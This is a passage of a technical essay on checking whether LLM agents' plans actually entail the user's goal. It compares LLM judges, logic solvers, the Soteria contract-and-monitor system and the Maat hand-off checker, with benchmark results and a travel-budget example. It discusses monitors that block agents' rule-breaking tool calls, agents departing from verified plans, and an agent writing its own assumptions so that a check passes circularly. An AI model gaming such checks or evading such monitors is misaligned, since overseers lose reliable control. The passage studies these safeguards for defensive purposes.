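In a healthcare example, a new rule requires patients to consult a specialist before receiving long-term treatment. The analyst adds this condition to the treatment goal. No existing subgoal satisfies it, so the program adds one called "Consult Specialist". Another rule requires an allergy check before any test. The step that looks up the patient's record already covers allergies, so the program links that step to the test instead of creating a new step. The example demonstrates the method but doesn't measure its accuracy.

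For the Lisbon plan, the list would include "finance informed by Friday", and the new subgoal would be exactly what the plan needs.

The budget is harder to check because no single subgoal states the total. Simple subtraction would list "total at most €9,000" as missing even with the revised caps. Deb and Chaki allow for background rules that connect conditions, so an analyst could add a rule that these three caps imply the total. But a person or program still has to do the arithmetic behind that rule.

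The automatic repair also works less well for the budget. It would add the subgoal "total at most €9,000", and the plan would then pass the check without including any way to keep the total down. Deb and Chaki present such additions as prompts for an analyst to rethink the design.

### Asking a language model

The simplest way to check an agent's plan is to give an LLM judge the original request and the list of subgoals. A suitable question for the judge is whether the subgoals are sufficient to guarantee the overall goal. Winikoff (2019) asks this in *Towards Deriving Verification Properties* about a robot that looks after an elderly person at home. The subgoals for keeping the person healthy are enough food, enough drink and the right medication. These aren't sufficient, because health also takes exercise and company.

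Asking the judge for a counterexample is probably better than asking for a yes or no. The prompt could be "Describe a situation in which every subgoal succeeds and the user still doesn't get what they asked for." For the original Lisbon plan, a good answer would be that each booking reaches its cap and the trip costs €9,700, which the agent can verify by adding three numbers. If the judge finds no counterexample, the agent can't tell whether the plan is complete or the judge missed something.

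This check needs only one extra model call per plan and no formal language, but its accuracy is harder to establish. *OSWorld-Pro* reports close agreement between the judge and human annotators on whether an agent met a subgoal, which the judge can compare with evidence from the run. A gap in a plan leaves no such evidence, so the judge has to predict how the plan could fail.

Another indirect comparison comes from experiments by He and colleagues, where one baseline, NeMo Guardrails, uses a language model to judge each action before the agent takes it. With Claude Opus 4.6 on airline tasks, 82% of runs broke no rule, with or without the judge. On retail tasks, the share was 87.7% without the judge and 86.8% with it. The judge helped more on file and document tasks, where the share rose from 55.8% to 69.8%.

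That judge assessed one action at a time. A judge that reads the whole plan could also detect that no later step informs finance, so these results may understate how well it would do. They still show that adding a model as a judge doesn't reliably prevent violations, even when the rules are written down.

### Handing the plan to a solver

A solver searches for values that make a set of formulas true. To use one, a model or a person translates the request, subgoals and domain assumptions into logic, then asks the solver to satisfy:

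G₁ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ ∧ Dom ∧ ¬G

Here ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not", so the formula describes a situation in which every subgoal succeeds and the parent goal fails. If the solver finds one, the plan has a gap. For the original caps, the solver could return *f* = 5,000, *h* = 3,200 and *m* = 1,500. If no such situation exists, the plan passes, as long as a separate query shows that the subgoals and assumptions are consistent.

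Van Lamsweerde compares using a solver with using a theorem prover, which tries to prove the guarantee directly. A theorem prover needs an expert to guide it and gives little indication of what is wrong when the proof fails, whereas a solver's counterexample can suggest the missing subgoal.

When goals involve sequences of events, a pass does not prove entailment, because the solver examines only the objects the user selects and only sequences up to a maximum length. A pass rules out counterexamples within those limits, but a longer one could still exist.

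The computation is unlikely to be the hardest part for an ordinary plan. Mylopoulos (2019) reports that solvers can handle goal models with around a thousand elements, and the Lisbon plan has fewer than ten. Translating the plan takes more effort, because every requirement has to be written as a formula.

Ready-made patterns can save some of that effort. Van Lamsweerde describes a catalogue of common ways to split a goal, an approach he traces to *Formal Refinement Patterns for Goal-Driven Requirements Elaboration* (Darimont and van Lamsweerde, 1996). Experts prove each pattern correct once, and engineers then fill in the details for their own project. In the milestone pattern, for example, the start of the job leads to an intermediate result, which leads to the target. An engineer who has written only half of the split can use the pattern to find the other half.

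A pattern for budgets would be especially simple. If each cost stays within its cap and the caps add up to no more than the limit, the total stays within the limit. Once someone has proved this, an agent can check any budget of this kind just by adding up the caps.

Solvers can build plans as well as check them. He and colleagues discuss LLM+P, which passes the planning to a conventional planning program. That program produces sound plans but can represent only fairly simple facts about the world. They also cite VeriPlan, which has a language model translate a user's rules into logic and then checks a schedule against them. Its schedules are fixed sequences with no branches, so they can't include instructions for what to do if the hotel is full.

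Travel suits this approach because many of its constraints are numbers and dates. External checking programs also helped later systems on TravelPlanner. A solver that has the prices of ten flights, ten hotels and ten meeting rooms can search for a combination that costs at most €9,000, without capping each booking. But it needs the prices before it chooses, and they have to stay the same until the agent pays. Caps are still useful when the agent discovers prices as it goes.

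### Contracts on reusable subplans

Soteria, the system that He and colleagues built, moves much of the proof work out of the individual task. It keeps a library of subplans for standard procedures, such as cancelling a reservation or issuing a refund. Each subplan has a contract, which states what must be true before it starts and what it guarantees when it ends. The agent writes a short top-level plan that calls these subplans, and a program called Dafny then tries to prove three things about it:

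- Every tool call meets the tool's requirements.
- The plan can't get stuck before reaching an end point.
- Every path through the plan obeys the domain's policies.

In one example, an airline's policy allows a cancellation only within 24 hours of booking, and only after the agent has confirmed that the customer hasn't flown any part of the trip. The agent plans to look up the reservation, calculate how long ago it was booked, and cancel if that was within 24 hours. Soteria rejects the plan because it doesn't include a check for flown flights, and the agent has to repair it before making any calls. The agent can retry up to eight times, then continues with the best partly verified plan.

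The check also covers actions that must happen later. Some of the file tasks require the agent to read a file back after writing it. A judge that looks at one call at a time can block a bad write, but it can't ensure a later read. Soteria checks that every successful path through the plan includes the read. The same check would work for a rule that the agent must inform finance after confirming the bookings.

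While the agent works, a monitor checks each proposed tool call against the rules and blocks any that break them. The agent can then use the verified plan to find an alternative.

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four. The airline and retail tasks come from τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, and the file tasks are a selection from another benchmark, Toolathlon.

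| Tasks | Safeguard | Completed | Completed without a violation | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | None | 64.0% | 52.0% | $0.32 |
| | Judge on each action | 70.0% | 54.0% | $0.33 |
| | Soteria | 88.0% | 88.0% | $0.80 |
| Retail (114) | None | 53.5% | 46.5% | $0.37 |
| | Judge on each action | 43.0% | 38.6% | $0.35 |
| | Soteria | 90.4% | 90.4% | $0.64 |
| Files and documents (43) | None | 30.2% | 11.6% | $0.97 |
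| | Judge on each action | 20.9% | 9.3% | $0.90 |
| | Soteria | 18.6% | 18.6% | $0.43 |

Soteria had no violations with any model, which is not very surprising because the monitor blocks whatever breaks the formal rules and the researchers count violations against those same rules. The improvement in completed airline and retail tasks is better evidence that the system is useful. On the file tasks, though, Opus completed 13 of 43 with no safeguards and 8 with Soteria, so Soteria has an advantage there only if completions that broke a rule are excluded.

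The airline and retail tasks cost about twice as much or more because the agent writes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. The file tasks need only one plan, and Soteria cut their cost by more than half. These figures exclude the work of preparing the rules, which took people a few hours for each of the three benchmarks.

Another experiment added the parts of the system one at a time on the 50 airline tasks:

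| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| Also verify the plan | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| Also use reusable subplans | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| Also block bad calls | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Success here means completing the task without a violation. Verifying the plan led to success on one more task for GPT-5.4-mini and no additional tasks for Gemini. Most of the gain came when the monitor started blocking bad calls. An agent can depart from a verified plan, so a proof about the plan only partly guarantees what the agent will do. However, the monitor might help less if the agent had no verified plan to return to.

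With subplans, GPT-5.4-mini produced a verified plan in 65 of 68 planning attempts, compared with 38 of 60 when it had to write each plan from scratch. The typical plan shrank from 11 steps to 8.

Yet the same model failed 20 of the 50 airline tasks. If the figures come from the same runs, at most three of those failures involved an unverified plan. Some of the others were probably mistakes in carrying out the plan. But none of Soteria's three proofs compares the plan with the user's request. If a customer asks for a cancellation and a refund, a plan that only cancels could pass all three, provided no policy requires the refund.

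Soteria's method could be extended into a full entailment check by adding the request as one more condition to prove at the end of the plan. But the contract for a cancellation subplan guarantees only that the reservation is either cancelled or, if the policy forbids cancellation, unchanged. A strict check for cancellation would therefore reject every plan that uses this subplan. To avoid this, the parent goal would have to be "cancel the reservation if the policy allows it, and otherwise leave it alone". The Lisbon request has the same problem if a hotel subplan can end by reporting that nothing suitable is available.

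### How the check can be wrong

**False assumptions.** The revised Lisbon caps guarantee that the trip stays within budget only if there are no other costs. If the hotel adds a tourist tax of €10 a person, the bill could reach €9,120 even if every cap is met. The proof would still be valid, but its assumption that there are no other costs would be false.

One of Winikoff's rules for the care robot is that if the robot reminds someone to do something, they do it. Under this rule, a plan to remind someone about their medication guarantees that they take it. Winikoff acknowledges that the rule is too strong, since people ignore reminders, and suggests that probabilities would describe the effect of a reminder better.

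Van Lamsweerde recommends looking for obstacles, conditions that would make a goal fail. For example, an ambulance on its way to an incident could break down, get stuck in traffic or get lost. Engineers then estimate how likely and how serious each obstacle is, and add subgoals for the ones that matter. Looking for obstacles can expose a bad assumption, but only if someone knows enough about the domain to think of the obstacle.

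Soteria tests some of its assumptions during the run. It stops if a tool returns something the tool's contract rules out, because its proofs relied on that contract. This check wouldn't reveal a cost that no tool reports.

An assumption can also make the check circular. Suppose the agent records as a fact about the world that "once the three bookings are confirmed, the offsite is arranged". Almost any plan with three bookings will then pass. An agent that writes its own assumptions could do this without intending to cheat, so someone should review assumptions that mention the parent goal.

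Missing assumptions cause the opposite error. If the company's booking system automatically notifies finance, the plan doesn't need a subtask for that, but a check that isn't given this fact will report a gap.

An entailment check can mislead if the requirements are translated into formulas incorrectly, because a solver can prove only what follows from the formulas. If "reach every room without climbing stairs" becomes "the hotel has a lift", the solver will accept a plan for a hotel with a lift and six steps up to the front door. He et al. had a language model draft their rules, then reviewed them by hand, clause by clause. They still found wrong or missing rules when they audited the results. The final sets had only 24 to 41 formulas, so careful reviewers can miss such mistakes even in a short list.

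The customer-service rules stay the same from one task to the next, so the review is worth the time, but each user's request is new. Few people would spend hours formalising a request for a trip that takes an afternoon to book, so the agent would have to do most of the translation itself. Showing the user a plain-language version of the formulas would help them catch some errors.

**A vague parent goal.** Winikoff argues that nobody can state "keep the person safe" as a formula, so he works out specific requirements for the robot instead, such as accompanying the person when they leave the house. Van Lamsweerde calls aims "soft goals" if they help people compare options but have no clear point at which they are met. The Lisbon team's wish to stay near the river is a soft goal.

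Replacing a vague goal with specific conditions makes the check possible, but a plan can then meet the conditions and still miss the goal. For example, "near the river" might become "within 500 metres of the river", and a plan could guarantee that distance but put the team beside a motorway. Only the user can say whether the condition captures what they wanted.

A language model judging a plan may approve it because it resembles a good plan. Flights, a hotel and a meeting room sound like a complete offsite, and food, drink and medication sound like a complete plan for staying healthy. If the same model wrote the plan, it may make the same assumptions when it judges it.

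One way to measure this is to damage some plans that people have confirmed are complete. A tester could delete the message to finance from one copy of the Lisbon plan and raise the hotel cap by €500 in another, then mix both with undamaged plans. The judge's answers would show how many gaps it misses and how many good plans it rejects. The tester should report results for the two kinds of damage separately, since a judge that detects a missing message may still miss that three caps add up to the wrong total.

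## Which of these failures would an entailment check catch?

An entailment check on the plan could catch decomposition gaps before the agent starts work. It couldn't catch a constraint that the agent forgets later or a run that ends early, because the plan may be sound in both cases. Repeating the check during the work and at the end would catch more, as long as the harness keeps the original request and verifies what the agent did. No one seems to have tested this directly on language-model agents. The closest experiments suggest that checking work against the goal can help, but that a sound plan helps little if the agent doesn't follow it, and that a badly configured check can do more harm than good.

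### Three moments for the check

Before work starts, the check has only intended results to go on. As the agent finishes subtasks, verified facts can replace the subgoals. With F for a verified fact, and the other symbols as before, the check takes three forms:

Plan check: {G₁, …, Gₙ, Dom} ⊨ G

Hand-off check: {F₁, …, Fₖ, Gₖ₊₁, …, Gₙ, Dom} ⊨ G

Final check: {F₁, …, Fₙ, Dom} ⊨ G

The original Lisbon plan fails all three, at very different costs.

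| Moment | Flights | Hotel | Meeting room | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any booking | Up to €5,000 | Up to €3,200 | Up to €1,500 | €9,700 |
| After paying for the flights | €4,800 | Up to €3,200 | Up to €1,500 | €9,500 |
| After all three bookings | €4,800 | €3,100 | €1,400 | €9,300 |

Before it books anything, the agent only has to change the caps. After it books the flights, it has to find a cheaper hotel or room, and after it makes all three bookings, it can only cancel something or tell the user.

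With flights at €4,400, the first two checks would still have failed, but the final check would have passed the lucky €8,900 trip.

A hand-off check is also useful whenever the agent rewrites its plan, since the new version may omit something the old one covered. At every stage, the harness has to take its facts from the booking system, not from a subagent's report.

### Which patterns can each check catch?

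| Failure | Plan check | Hand-off check | Final check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition gap | Yes, if the written goal includes the missing part | Yes, but perhaps after the agent has spent money | Yes, as an unmet requirement |
| Constraint left out when splitting the task | Yes, if the check reads the instructions each subagent will receive | Yes, if it uses the original request | Yes, if it uses the original request |
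| Constraint lost during the work | No, because the plan still contains it | Yes, with evidence about that constraint | Yes, with evidence about that constraint |
| Premature termination | No, because the plan may be complete | Rarely, because the run may end before another hand-off | Yes, if the run can't end until the check passes |
| Interpretation drift | No, because it hasn't happened yet | Yes, if it uses the original request | Yes, if it uses the original request |
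| Misreading at the start | No | No | No |

The plan check is best at catching decomposition gaps. It would reject a plan with no message to finance, and one in which three subagents choose their own dates, because nothing in that plan guarantees that the dates match. It would miss a later change that undoes finished work, such as moving everyone's flight to before the meeting. A hand-off check would catch this change only if it used the current bookings, since a list of completed subtasks would still show the flights as done.

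An entailment check can catch a constraint lost during the work because it counts missing evidence against the result. "Hotel booked for €3,100" doesn't entail step-free rooms, so the check fails until someone confirms that the rooms are step-free. It also catches early stopping, since rooms on hold don't entail confirmed rooms, however confident the closing message sounds.

Whether the check catches drift depends on where it gets the goal. Suppose the agent's notes now describe the task as finding the cheapest beds in Lisbon. A hostel dormitory satisfies that goal, so a check against the notes will pass it, but a check against the user's message will not. If the user changes the request, the harness should update the goal from the user's new message, not from the agent's account of it.

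An entailment check never catches an initial misreading, because the misreading becomes part of the written goal. If the database agent that took "churned" to mean 30 days without a login writes that definition into the goal, then the plan, each hand-off and the final list of users will all match it. The user could spot the mistake by reading the definition. A second model that translates the request independently might also produce a different definition, though it could easily produce the same one.

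### A rough count

The failure labels in MAST give some idea of how much each check could catch. The sorting below is rough and isn't Cemri and colleagues' own, so others might place some modes differently.

| MAST modes | Share of labels | Earliest check likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect verification, missing or incomplete verification, premature termination | 23.5% | Usually the final check |
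| Lost conversation history, task derailment | 10.2% | Hand-off check |
| Disobeyed task specification | 11.8% | Plan check if the plan dropped the requirement, otherwise a later one |
| The other eight modes | 54.5% | Mostly none |

On this sorting, checks at all three moments could catch at most 45.5% of the labelled failures. A plan check alone could catch some of the 11.8%, plus any decomposition gaps that annotators recorded as verification failures. The largest debatable case is failure to recognise when to stop, which accounts for 12.4% of labels and is in the bottom row. Having the harness end the run as soon as the final check passes would help with some of these failures.

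These shares are upper limits on the fraction of failure labels the check could catch, so they don't show how many more tasks would succeed. A run with three labels may fail for a reason the check can't detect. The check may also find a fault the agent can't repair. MAST has no category for most of the failures that Li and colleagues collected from GitHub.

Correcting an error doesn't necessarily save the run, either. In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) studied local errors that don't decide the outcome alone, such as a failed tool call or an invented detail. Their 1,828 traces came from nine pairings of a multi-agent system with a benchmark, many of them running on GPT-4o. At least one such error appeared in 75.2% of failed traces, but also in 54.3% of successful ones.

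They then took 50 failed and 50 successful traces from each of seven combinations and restarted the systems at the point of an error. In one version they left the error in place, and in the other they replaced the faulty step with a correction from Gemini 3.1 Pro. In four combinations, the share of failed runs that then succeeded was 23 to 46 percentage points higher with the correction than with restarting alone. In the other three, the correction made no clear difference.

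All four clear gains came on exam-style questions, three of them on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. The two web-research benchmarks, which are more like ordinary agent work, showed no clear gain. Gemini may also have been stronger than the models it was correcting, so some of its corrections could have moved a run closer to the answer as well as removing an error. Corrections could also do damage, since 98.0% of successful MetaGPT runs stayed successful after a plain restart but only 91.7% did after a correction.

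Any future trial of an entailment check would need to compare it with simply restarting the agent, because a check that sends work back also gives the agent another attempt. On one set of maths problems, restarting with the error left in place rescued 42.1% of failed runs.

### Does checking against the overall goal help?

Cemri and colleagues tested something similar on ChatDev. Adding a check against the high-level objective raised its success by 15.6%, and defining the agents' roles more clearly raised it by 9.4%.

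These are probably percentage points, because five and three extra successes in 32 tasks round to exactly those figures. (Their ProgramDev set has 30 problems, and no whole number out of 30 gives either figure.) If there were 32 tasks, the two changes differ by only two successes, too few to show that one works better. The gains are also uncertain. Even if neither change made ChatDev fail a task it could already do, a two-sided sign test gives p = 0.06 for the objective check and p = 0.25 for the clearer roles.

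The experiment supports checking work against the overall goal as well as against its parts. It provides little evidence about checking plans, because the added step examined the work. Many failures remained, and Cemri and colleagues report that completion rates were still low after both changes.

A direct trial would give the same agents the same tasks with and without an entailment check on their plans. In the group without the check, it would send some plans back at random so that both groups got the same number of attempts. No published experiment seems to have done this. Soteria's airline experiment comes closest, but its proofs covered policies rather than the user's request, and by themselves they added at most one success in 50 tasks.

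According to He and colleagues, the proofs raised the cost of a task from $0.102 to $0.150 for GPT-5.4-mini and from $0.112 to $0.150 for Gemini 3 Flash. For GPT-5.4-mini, the 47% increase comes to $2.40 over the 50 tasks, for one additional success. That is cheap if a mistake means cancelling someone's flight, but the gain could be chance.

The plan may have been more useful when combined with the monitor that blocks forbidden calls. He and colleagues also tested AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts, two systems that check rules while the agent works but have no verified plan. With Claude Opus 4.6 on the airline tasks, the agent completed 56% and 50% of tasks without violations under those systems, compared with 88% under Soteria. But those systems also let some violations through, so they differ from Soteria in more than the plan. The experiment did not test Soteria's monitor without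 the plan, which would have shown how much the plan contributed.

### A sound plan helps only if the agent follows it

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, measured how often agents follow their own plans. They tested three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) on household tasks in the ALFWorld simulation, two sets of web tasks, and SWE-bench Verified. In the basic version, the agent wrote a plan and then worked in the usual loop with the plan in its context. A program checked whether the agent's actions included every step of the plan in order, allowing other actions in between.

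On ALFWorld, SWE-bench and one web benchmark, agents kept to the plan in 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model. (The low end is 22% in the paper's summary, but its results include Gemma at 12% on SWE-bench.) On the other web benchmark, WebArena, the range was 42% to 68%.

Agents kept to longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they kept to 37–50% of plans with four or five steps and 5–21% of those with six or seven. Having more steps to miss explains only part of the drop. If the average agent had the same chance of completing each step in both groups, it would have kept to about 28% of the longer plans, but the actual average was about 12%.

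These rates are rough because matching actions to steps is hard even for people. On 100 ALFWorld runs, two annotators agreed at a kappa of only 0.35, and the program's agreement with each of them was about as low. An agent can also have a good reason to leave a plan, such as finding the object it wants in the first cupboard it opens.

In one version of the same experiments, the agent had to carry out a step, look at the result and revise the remaining steps if necessary. On ALFWorld, agents completed every planned step in all of these runs but succeeded at the task in only 55% to 66% of them. "Completed" may mean only that the agent had carried out the step, so either the plans had gaps or some steps didn't achieve what they were supposed to. A plan check could have helped with the gaps but not with the steps that fell short.

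Agents also met the overall goal without finishing every subgoal. In another version, a lead agent divided each task into subgoals for workers, and DeepSeek completed the full plan on 37% of tasks but succeeded on 84%. If both figures come from the same runs, at least 47% of runs succeeded with part of the plan undone. A final check that required every subgoal would have rejected all of those runs, but a check that compared the facts with the parent goal could have passed them.

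Making the agent follow a plan raised success. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek's success rate rose from 48% with the plan only in its context to 84% when the harness handed each subgoal to a worker. It reached 92% when the harness carried out several candidate plans and chose the best result, but that version gets more attempts. On SWE-bench, handing out subgoals raised DeepSeek's success rate from 36% to 44%. The harness also changed how the agents divided the work, so the gains don't come only from following the plan.

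Oota and colleagues also had a language model score the quality of each ALFWorld plan from 0 to 3. The scores barely predicted success, with correlations no stronger than 0.18. This is weaker evidence against plan checks than it looks, because most average scores were between 2.4 and 2.9, which leaves little variation to correlate with success, and because a plan can score well for general quality while missing one requirement. But a good score from a language-model judge is clearly not a substitute for checking what the agent does.

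### Contract checks at hand-offs

Maat is a program that checks messages between agents against a written contract. In one demonstration, a pricing agent applies a 40% discount when the contract allows only 10%. The arithmetic is right and the message is correctly formatted, but Maat blocks it before it reaches the agent that writes the invoice. Maat isn't a full entailment check, because it tests whether the current message breaks a rule, not whether the remaining work will achieve the goal.

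*Maat* (Elina, 2026) reports 522 trials in six simulated workflows, each with 6 to 15 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5. Elina works for SynWe Group, the company that makes Maat. The researchers planted errors in the data and compared runs in which Maat could stop the work with runs that had no checks.

The corrected version of the article withdraws the original claim that Maat improved the results in all six workflows. Some of the scoring programs had given full marks whenever Maat stopped a run early, even if nothing was wrong. Elina then reviewed all 94 stops by hand. Maat had caught a planted error in 45 of them and a different real error in 13, and one was a justified request for help. The other 35 (37%) were false alarms.

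| Workflow | Stops | False alarms | Score change, leaving out unexplained stops | Score change, counting unexplained stops as failed work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales to invoice | 20 | 8 | +29.1% | −15.9% |
| Hospital triage | 22 | 17 | +11.1% | −60.8% |
| Software development | 7 | 3 | +0.8% | −23.1% |
| Process discovery | 5 | 0 | +7.7% | +7.7% |
| Online retail | 18 | 1 | +10.6% | +8.3% |
| Health insurance | 22 | 6 | +19.1% | −21.1% |

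An unexplained stop is a stop that the corrected scoring couldn't link to a verified error. The last column better reflects what a company would have experienced, because its work would have stopped whether or not the stop was explained. By that measure, Maat made four of the six workflows worse.

Even the gains need careful interpretation, because a run that Maat stopped for a good reason gets full marks although nobody receives a finished invoice or insurance decision. For the Lisbon trip, blocking an overpriced hotel would protect the budget but leave the team without a place to stay.

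The false alarms came from mistakes in Maat and its settings. In 22 cases, a safety mechanism had carried over its state from earlier trials and made the checks too strict. In eight, Maat treated a valid empty answer, such as a patient having no allergies, as missing information. In four, it compared a correct refusal of an insurance claim with the payment due on a valid claim. In the remaining case, it read transaction counts as tax rates. Elina has since fixed these faults and replayed the saved outputs, but hasn't reported new live runs.

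The software workflow gained almost nothing even when the stops were justified. Elina attributes this to the workflow's agents repeatedly going back to the original specification, which often let them correct an error themselves. If that is right, giving every agent the user's request may achieve much of what a hand-off check does, at lower cost.

### False alarms, rigid plans and short tasks

A false alarm does the least harm before the work starts, when the agent only has to revise the plan. In Maat's trials, a false alarm ended the run. A harness could reduce the damage at hand-offs by requesting the missing evidence or referring the case to a person before it stops anything. Elina suggests starting in a mode that records problems without acting on them, so people can correct the rules first.

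The check can also reject a good plan. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote whole plans from scratch for Soteria, only 23.3% passed at the first attempt. With reusable subplans, 48.5% passed, and most of the remaining failures were errors in the plan's formal syntax. An agent that writes its plans in ordinary language would avoid those errors but couldn't get a proof.

Agents whose plans have been checked may stick to them even when circumstances change. Oota and colleagues compared fixed plans with plans that the agent could revise after each step, so their results partly test this concern.

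| Model | ALFWorld, fixed | ALFWorld, revisable | SWE-bench, fixed | SWE-bench, revisable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.6% | 63.3% | 37.2% | 39.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 55.0% | 66.2% | 30.3% | 23.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 51.5% | 55.0% | 24.7% | 17.0% |

Revising the plan helped all three models on the household tasks, but two of the three did better with a fixed plan on the software tasks. A fixed plan therefore hurts in some settings and apparently helps in others. An agent can also revise a checked plan as long as the harness checks each new version, which takes another model call or proof.

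This effort is hard to justify on short tasks. An agent changing one calendar entry has little to decompose and can look at the calendar afterwards. Elina likewise lists contract checks as a poor fit for short, inexpensive workflows and for work whose errors are harmless or easy to reverse.

### What would cheaper measures catch?

An end-to-end test compares the finished result with the request and ignores the plan. For Lisbon, this would mean adding up the three bills, looking for the confirmations and the message to finance, and asking the hotel about stairs. This is the same as the final check, and it could catch everything in that column of the table without anyone writing down subgoals. It has the same weakness with misreadings. A test that covers less than the user wants will also pass unusable work, as METR's experiment with project maintainers suggests.

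The main drawback of checking only at the end is that it may catch a mistake too late to undo it. This is usually acceptable for software, because a programmer can throw away code that fails a test. An earlier check is most useful just before an action that nobody can undo, such as paying for non-refundable flights.

The agent could do that earlier check informally by listing each requirement from the request and writing beside it the subtask that will satisfy it. A blank beside "inform finance" would show that the message was missing. To check the budget, the agent would also have to add up the caps. Neither step proves that the plan is complete, but both are quick, and a person can easily read the results.

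Two of the remedies for lost constraints also compare well with a plan check. Keeping the exact request in the agent's context adds even less overhead and has better experimental support. A spending limit in the payment tool applies even if the plan allows the agent to spend more.

A formal check makes more sense when the same rules apply to many tasks. Three hours spent preparing rules for 10,000 refund requests comes to about one second per request.
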